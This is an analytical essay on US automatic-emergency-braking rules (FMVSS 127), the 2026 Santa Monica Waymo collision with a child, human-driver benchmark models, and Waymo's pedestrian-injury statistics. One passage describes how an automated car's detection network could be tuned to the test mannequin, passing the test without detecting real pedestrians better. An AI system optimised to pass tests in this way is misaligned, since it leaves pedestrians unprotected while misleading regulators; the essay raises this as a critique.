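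The child behind the parked cars moves at walking pace. She comes into view about 2.2 m from the middle of the car's path and reaches it 1.6 s later. A car at 50 km/h covers 22 m in that time and needs about 21 m to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². If she ran at 10 km/h instead, the same car would hit her at about 42 km/h. The car's pass therefore depends on the test's assumption about how suddenly children appear, which gives it just enough room to stop.

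### The mannequin as the definition of a pedestrian

In each scene, the requirement not to hit the mannequin amounts to

for every car speed in the listed range: G (distance to mannequin > 0)

This is a system-level specification, and it uses the true distance because the testers can measure where the mannequin is. Anyone with a suitable track and equipment can repeat the test, and nobody has to decide whether the mannequin counts as a pedestrian.

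The specification covers every speed in the range, including speeds that nobody has tested. Testing can therefore reveal a violation, but passing at some speeds doesn't prove that the car would pass at the others. US manufacturers certify their own cars, so they need to be confident about the whole range.

The other values in the table are mostly fixed. The mannequin never stops halfway, turns back or crosses at an angle, and it crosses from the left only in daylight. So none of the six scenes matches the Tempe crash, in which Elaine Herzberg crossed from the left at night.

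The tests also leave out wheelchair users, people lying in the road, groups and cyclists. In Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023), Ken McLeod of the League of American Bicyclists welcomed the proposed rule but objected that vehicle safety tests had again left out cyclists.

Engineers can also tune a car to the mannequin. A network trained on thousands of pictures of it may learn its outline or the swing of its legs, and pass the test without detecting people any better. Engineers could do this without intending to cheat, by keeping whichever software changes improve the test results. SMIRK's anomaly detector, for example, performed much worse on a road worker than on a businesswoman.

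The standard in effect defines "drive into" as any contact with the mannequin, so a car that stops a centimetre short passes. A car that slows from 60 to 5 km/h before touching the mannequin fails, just like a car that never brakes, although the slower impact would harm a real pedestrian far less.

An earlier voluntary commitment, which 20 carmakers made in 2016, did give credit for slowing down. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualified if it cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A car could therefore qualify even if it hit the target at 15 mph in the 25 mph test. The target in both tests was a vehicle, not a pedestrian.

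### The general duty to brake

Standard No. 127 also contains a more general duty, which refers to pedestrians instead of the mannequin:

| | General duty | Test requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in front of the car | A pedestrian | An adult or child mannequin |
| What the car must do | Warn, and brake when a collision is imminent | Warn, and brake so that there is no collision |
| Car's speed | Above 10 and below 73 km/h | From 10 km/h up to 50–65 km/h, depending on the scene |
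| Movements covered | Any | The six scenes |
| Surroundings | The test conditions | The test conditions |

The general duty covers more people and higher speeds, but like SMIRK's driving tests, it requires the car only to brake, not to avoid the collision. The standard doesn't define "pedestrian" or "imminent", so people can disagree about whether a car has violated the general duty, but not about whether it touched a mannequin.

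The test conditions also limit the general duty. They leave out light levels between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, which include dusk and street lighting. They also exclude stationary objects within 7.4 m of either side of the car's path, except those that are part of the scene. Read literally, the general duty therefore doesn't apply on a street with lamp posts or parked cars, or in the rain. NHTSA or a court might interpret it more broadly.

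Even on a literal reading of the general duty, a car could pass every test and still violate it, for example by recognising only mannequins or by switching off its pedestrian braking at 66 km/h.

Another general requirement is that the system continuously check itself for malfunctions, including blocked sensors, and alert the driver if it can no longer meet the standard. The current text has no test for this, but NHTSA proposed one in November 2026.

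### Tests against false braking

A car that braked for everything could pass all the pedestrian tests, so the standard also includes two tests for false braking, both in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives towards a steel plate like those used to cover holes at roadworks. In the other, it drives between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 m apart. Testers run each test with and without the driver braking, and the automatic system must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to any braking by the driver.

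This limit still permits a lot of unnecessary braking. At 0.24 g, a car travelling at 80 km/h stops in 105 m. The test starts 111 m from the plate, so a car could stop in front of the plate without reaching the limit.

Neither test includes a person for whom the car shouldn't brake, yet the pedestrian tests require cars to brake early. In the first scene, a car at 60 km/h with the same reaction time and brakes as before needs 28 m to stop, so it has to start reacting 1.7 s before it would reach the mannequin. If the car is 1.9 m wide, the mannequin is still nearly 2 m from its path at that moment. A woman about to stop at the kerb could look the same. A car tuned to pass this test may brake for her, and the standard doesn't measure how often that happens.

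### Darkness and reflective clothing

IIHS, a research organisation funded by insurers, introduced its own pedestrian-braking test in 2019 and later added night-time runs. In December 2026 it wrote that current systems can typically detect pedestrians. NHTSA was less positive. Its press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reported that cars from the 2025 model year had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests.

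These statements are compatible, because a car can detect a pedestrian and still brake too late. Neither organisation gave a failure rate, and NHTSA didn't separate its results for pedestrians from those for other vehicles, so the statements don't show how far current cars are from passing the dark scenes.

High-visibility clothing may also thwart pedestrian sensors, according to a warning attributed to IIHS in a headline in Claims Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025). This would be a serious weakness, since road workers and careful pedestrians wear such clothing to be seen. The standard varies the lighting and the mannequin's size and movement, but not its clothing, so a car could pass all 12 combinations and still fail to brake for a road worker in a reflective jacket.

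### Feasibility, cost and lives saved

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents GM, Toyota, Volkswagen and other carmakers, argues that the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology. Its main example concerns other vehicles rather than pedestrians. The Alliance says the requirement that a car avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph is unrealistic, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

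John Bozzella, who heads the Alliance, also objects because of false braking. He says that without substantial changes the standard would make cars behave unpredictably and confuse their drivers, and that manufacturers might stop selling some models. The early braking in the crossing scenes makes his concern about unpredictable behaviour plausible, but only data from real streets would show how often it would occur.

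When NHTSA announced the standard in 2024, it said that the technology was mature enough to require and that many vehicles would meet the standard before the deadline. It estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. That is just under $1 million for each life saved, without counting the injuries prevented. NHTSA put the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion. These estimates include crashes between vehicles, so pedestrians account for only part of the benefit.

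By November 2026, under a new administration, NHTSA had moved closer to the manufacturers' position. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. The trucking magazine Land Line quotes the agency's concern that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles under the current timetable. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking and on whether the requirements are practicable.

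Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls a delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, points out that manufacturers had more than five years to prepare and that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking. The 90% figure is weak evidence that cars could meet the standard, because a system that qualified under the voluntary commitment may still collide with the test target. NHTSA's own tests are better evidence, though they would be more persuasive if the agency published how often each car failed and in which scenes.

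### Status in late 2026

The Alliance and several manufacturers petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the standard in June 2024. NHTSA granted parts of the petitions that November but left the standard largely unchanged, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The Alliance then challenged the standard in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., on 17 January 2025.

Three days later, the incoming Trump administration ordered agencies to review recent rules. NHTSA postponed the effective date of the November amendments to 20 March 2025, as CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Delays Light Vehicle AEB Final Rule* (2025) reported. The deadline for manufacturers did not change. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 at the government's request, and it was still pending in November 2026.

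On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small-volume manufacturers would also get two more years, until 1 September 2032. The 2029 deadline remains in force until NHTSA considers public comments and issues a final rule, although the headline of its press release says that the department "extends" the mandate. The proposal would also clarify how far a car's speed may differ from the intended test speed. The current text allows 1.6 km/h either way, so a nominal 60 km/h test can be run at 61.6 km/h, which adds about 1.3 m to the stopping distance of the car in the earlier example.

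## The 2026 Santa Monica collision and comparison with a human driver

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran out from a line of cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car with nobody inside hit her, causing minor injuries. In the US pedestrian-braking test, by comparison, the child comes out from behind parked cars at walking pace. Waymo says an attentive human driver would have hit the girl much harder. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough before she appeared. Hitting her less hard than a human driver would have and being cautious enough beforehand are different requirements, and a car can meet either one while violating the other.

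### The collision and the investigations

The most detailed public account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from March. The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She crossed quickly between that vehicle and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

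According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB report confirms the 17 mph but gives no impact speed, so the under-6 mph figure comes from Waymo alone. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) noted that police did not report any injuries, but Waymo later reported minor ones to NHTSA.

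NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation on 28 January, says that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It describes the SUV that hid the girl as double-parked, whereas the NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, describes a queue at a stop sign. The girl was equally hard to see either way, but a specification that assumes people may step out from behind parked vehicles but not queuing ones would cover only NHTSA's version.

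NHTSA wants to know whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" close to a school at drop-off time, with children around. It is also examining how Waymo's cars should behave in and near school zones, whether they obey speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. The agency asked Waymo how its cars detect children and groups of children, but the public copy of Waymo's reply leaves out the answers.

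Neither agency has announced a conclusion. The NTSB's preliminary report leaves the probable cause open, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times in November 2026 mentioned NHTSA's investigation without giving an outcome.

### Waymo's attentive human

Waymo says its "peer-reviewed model" shows that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so the faster impact would be much more dangerous for her.

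Waymo's statement doesn't name the model. It is probably NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", which Waymo's safety hub mentions as its earlier benchmark for collision avoidance. In their papers on NIEON, Waymo's researchers build the imaginary driver in three steps:

1. **Starting the clock.** People study recordings of real conflicts and mark when the scene first departs from what a driver would expect, and when the danger has become clear. A car that slowly drifts out of its lane gives a long interval between the two moments. A child who runs out from behind an SUV gives a very short one.
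2. **Response time.** The researchers fit a formula to the response times of real drivers. The longer the evidence takes to build up, the longer the drivers take to respond.
3. **Braking.** The driver's deceleration builds up to a maximum, again at rates based on human data.

A simulation then puts this driver in the place of the automated one and calculates whether, and how fast, the car hits anyone.

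NIEON is a stricter benchmark than an average driver. It models a driver who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and who is already watching the right part of the road. The simulation estimates how this driver would have responded when the girl appeared, but it starts from the car's actual speed, so it does not account for how fast a human would have chosen to drive past the school.

The result is also sensitive to small changes in timing. If both the car and the human brake at a constant 7 m/s², the car takes 3.6 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the human takes 1.3 m to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The human therefore starts braking 2.3 m later, or 0.3 s at 17 mph. Responding a tenth of a second sooner would lower the human's impact speed from 14 to about 12 mph, and responding a tenth of a second later would raise it to about 16 mph.

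When fractions of a second matter, choosing when to start measuring the response time is a matter of judgement. It could start when the girl's head or foot first came into view, or when enough of her was visible to show that she was running. It also matters whether she has to be visible to the car's sensors or to somebody in the driver's seat. Waymo hasn't published these details for Santa Monica, so outsiders can't recalculate the 14 mph. But only a large error would reverse the comparison, because the human would have to respond 0.3 s sooner just to match the car.

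### The speed before she appeared

Constant braking over a fixed distance always reduces the square of the speed by the same amount. For the Waymo car that amount was 17² − 6², or 253 in squared miles per hour. A car would therefore have stopped before contact if it had started braking from any speed up to

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

The car was only about 1 mph too fast to stop. This calculation depends on several assumptions:

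- The car brakes equally hard from the lower speed, and the deceleration is constant.
- The braking starts equally far from the point of contact. A slower car would actually travel less far before it began to brake, so this assumption slightly understates the safe speed.
- The girl takes the same path, and the point of contact doesn't move.
- Waymo's rounded figures are exact. If the impact speed was 5 mph instead of 6, the limit rises to 16.2 mph.

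The girl was crossing from the car's left, and the car hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost got past. With the same braking and a response time of 0.2 s, a car approaching at 16.5 mph would have reached her path about a tenth of a second later. At a running speed of 3 m/s, she would have moved nearly 30 cm further in that time, which might have been enough for the car to miss her without stopping.

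The next table extends the calculation to other approach speeds. It assumes that the car responds in 0.2 s, that a human driver takes 0.3 s longer, and that both brake at 7 m/s². In both cases, the girl comes into view when the car is 5.1 m from the point of contact. The 0.2 s response time is invented, but these values reproduce Waymo's impact speeds for both drivers at 17 mph.

| Approach speed | Waymo car | Attentive human |
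|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (the speed limit there) | Hits her at 21 mph | Hits her at 25 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.6 m short | Hits her at 10 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops 2.0 m short | Stops 0.4 m short |

The table supports both claims. The car does better than the human at every speed, as Waymo says. But a human who slowed to 12 mph because it was drop-off time would have avoided the collision that the car had at 17 mph. The car had also been somewhat cautious, since it was driving 8 mph below the limit.

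Written as specifications, the two requirements look like this:

- Waymo's comparison: impact speed of the car ≤ impact speed of the human model, from the same approach speed
- NHTSA's question: approach speed ≤ a limit that depends on the place and the time

A car can satisfy Waymo's comparison at any approach speed. Under the same assumptions, a car that passed the queue at 40 mph would hit the girl at about 39 mph, while the human driver would hit her at 40 mph before starting to brake, so the car would satisfy the comparison. NHTSA's question has the opposite weakness. A car that drives past every school at 3 mph is cautious but would obstruct traffic, and nobody has yet defined "appropriate" numerically.

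The legal limits only partly determine what speed to specify. According to the NTSB, the collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. On the assumptions above, a car keeping to 15 mph would have stopped in time. If the Waymo car braked at 7 m/s², it began braking less than 9 m after the end of the slower zone. It could have left that zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph by accelerating gently, at about 0.7 m/s², so its speed when it began braking doesn't show that it broke the lower limit. The legal limit changes abruptly at the sign, although the danger was presumably much the same on both sides.

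Engineers could give the human model its own approach speed by measuring how fast drivers pass that school at 8:30 on a weekday, then starting the simulated human at a typical speed or at the speed of the more careful drivers. The comparison would then include the choice of place and time. This would also bring back the problem with learning rules from recorded traffic, because drivers may commonly go too fast near a school.

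### Careful and competent drivers in law

US federal law focuses on vehicle safety and leaves driving rules to the states, as the researcher Mark MacCarthy explains in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Elsewhere, lawmakers have included a comparison with a human driver in their rules for automated drivers.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government must also publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and Britain's roads safer than they would be without these cars.

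British courts apply nearly the same wording to human drivers, who are guilty of careless driving if they fall below the standard of a competent and careful driver. A court can find that someone drove too fast past a school even if they were within the speed limit. Read this way, the UK standard covers both NHTSA's question and Waymo's comparison, because a careful and competent driver slows down before a child appears and brakes quickly afterwards.

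The Act doesn't specify a response time, deceleration or approach speed. It also doesn't specify whether a car has to match the careful driver in every encounter or only on average over many miles. A fleet that prevents 100 injuries and causes one that a careful driver would have avoided meets the standard on average but not in every encounter. The statement of safety principles could settle this. The Department for Transport collected evidence for it between June and September 2025 and plans to put the full system into operation in the second half of 2027.

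UN Regulation No. 157 defines a human driver numerically, but only for judging systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It forbids these systems from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For cases where another vehicle cuts in, its guidance describes a competent and careful driver who takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk, another 0.75 s to start braking, and then 0.6 s to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). If this driver could have avoided the collision, the automated car should avoid it too.

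The UN's model driver takes 1.15 s to start braking, and at 17 mph a car travels 8.7 m in that time. In the Santa Monica reconstruction the girl appeared 5.1 m from the point of contact, so this driver would have hit her at the full 17 mph. This doesn't discredit the model, which the UN intended for motorway traffic and not for children near schools. But it shows that the predicted impact speed for "a careful human" can be 14 or 17 mph, depending on which driver model is used.

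UN negotiators have also drafted a regulation for all kinds of automated driving systems, with a vote planned for June 2026. The draft keeps the comparison with a competent and careful driver, but it relies mainly on the manufacturer to demonstrate safety through a safety case, tests and monitoring on the road. This approach is closer to the argument for SMIRK than to a formula.

The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require manufacturers, among other things, to set their own limits on risk, taking into account accident data and the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles. As an example, the regulation suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, wanted one a hundred times stricter.

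The EU regulation also requires a car to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden place, a rule that Graubohm and colleagues criticise. The Waymo car slowed from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h (6 mph). At exactly 6 mph the reduction would be 17.7 km/h, which is too little, and the car would have complied only if it hit the girl at 7.4 km/h (4.6 mph) or less. But a car that approached at 50 km/h and hit her at 30 km/h would have complied. Under this rule, as in Waymo's comparison, a car gets no credit for approaching slowly.

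### Pedestrian injuries per mile

More broadly, Waymo defends its cars by citing how rarely they injure anyone. Its latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the cars were in 86 fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 93%. This implies that the cars were in six or seven such crashes, compared with about 92 for human drivers.

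The previous edition of Waymo's safety hub, which runs to March 2026 and covers 220.6 million miles, gives the counts as 6 and 81. That is one crash every 37 million miles for Waymo and one every 2.7 million miles for human drivers. Waymo counts the crashes it has to report to NHTSA in which anybody was hurt, whoever was at fault. It calculates the human figure as follows:

1. It takes police-reported injury crashes of passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, without freeways, and divides them by the miles that people drove there.
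2. It raises the result, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.
3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since some districts are more dangerous than others.

The hub's table of crash types gives no confidence interval for pedestrians, but the counts are enough for a rough one. Waymo models crashes with a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for rare events. For six crashes, the 95% interval for the expected number over that distance is 2.2 to 13.1. Compared with 81, this is a reduction of between 84% and 97%. This calculation ignores the uncertainty in the 81.

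The correction for unreported crashes is the most obvious thing to question. Removing it lowers the 81 to about 55 and the reduction to 89%. Also using the upper end of the interval for Waymo still gives a reduction of 76%. So neither chance nor this correction seems enough to explain the difference.

A July 2026 IIHS study of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 also provides some independent support. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent per mile, close to the 82% that Waymo reports, but in Austin the overall crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. These figures cover all types of crashes, so they support the pedestrian figure only indirectly.

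Critics have several objections to such comparisons, some of which appear in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026):

- David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says the present system of data collection isn't good enough to keep monitoring the cars as fleets expand.
- Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University thinks that combined safety figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures.
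- The human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. Some critics therefore think the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, which a new car with a human driver would also have.

Waymo also acknowledges that its benchmark can't adjust for the time of day, because it uses yearly averages of distance driven. Crash rates are usually higher late at night, so this could make Waymo's cars look better or worse depending on when they drive.

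These statistics compare the cars with everyone who drives in those cities, including drunk drivers, whereas the 14 mph in Waymo's statement about Santa Monica is for a driver who is always sober and attentive. Waymo says it can't easily calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. The 93% reduction is relative to all drivers, so it doesn't establish how the cars compare with the careful and competent driver in UK law.

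Even a very low overall crash rate is weak evidence of how safe the cars are in one kind of place. Suppose that of the 81 crashes expected of human drivers, two would have involved children near a school at drop-off time. If Waymo's cars had four crashes of that kind and two of all other kinds, they would be twice as dangerous as human drivers in that setting, yet their total would still be six, a reduction of 93%. There is no evidence that the real crashes are distributed this way, but the total can't rule it out. A record with no such crashes would not be conclusive either, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers, with two such crashes expected, would have none about 14% of the time.

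The Santa Monica collision is presumably one of the six, since it happened before the end of March and Waymo reported a minor injury. It counts as one crash whether the car hit the girl at 6 or 14 mph, so the rate doesn't reflect the difference that Waymo's statement is about. Approaching at 17 mph instead of 25 affects the rate only through the crashes it prevents.

To compare self-driving cars with human drivers near schools, engineers would need a narrower rate, such as child injuries per million trips through a school zone. NHTSA has asked Waymo how often each of its cars has driven through a school zone and how often it has picked up or dropped off passengers there, but those numbers are missing from the public copy of Waymo's answers. A matching figure for human drivers would have to come from traffic counts outside schools at the same times of day.
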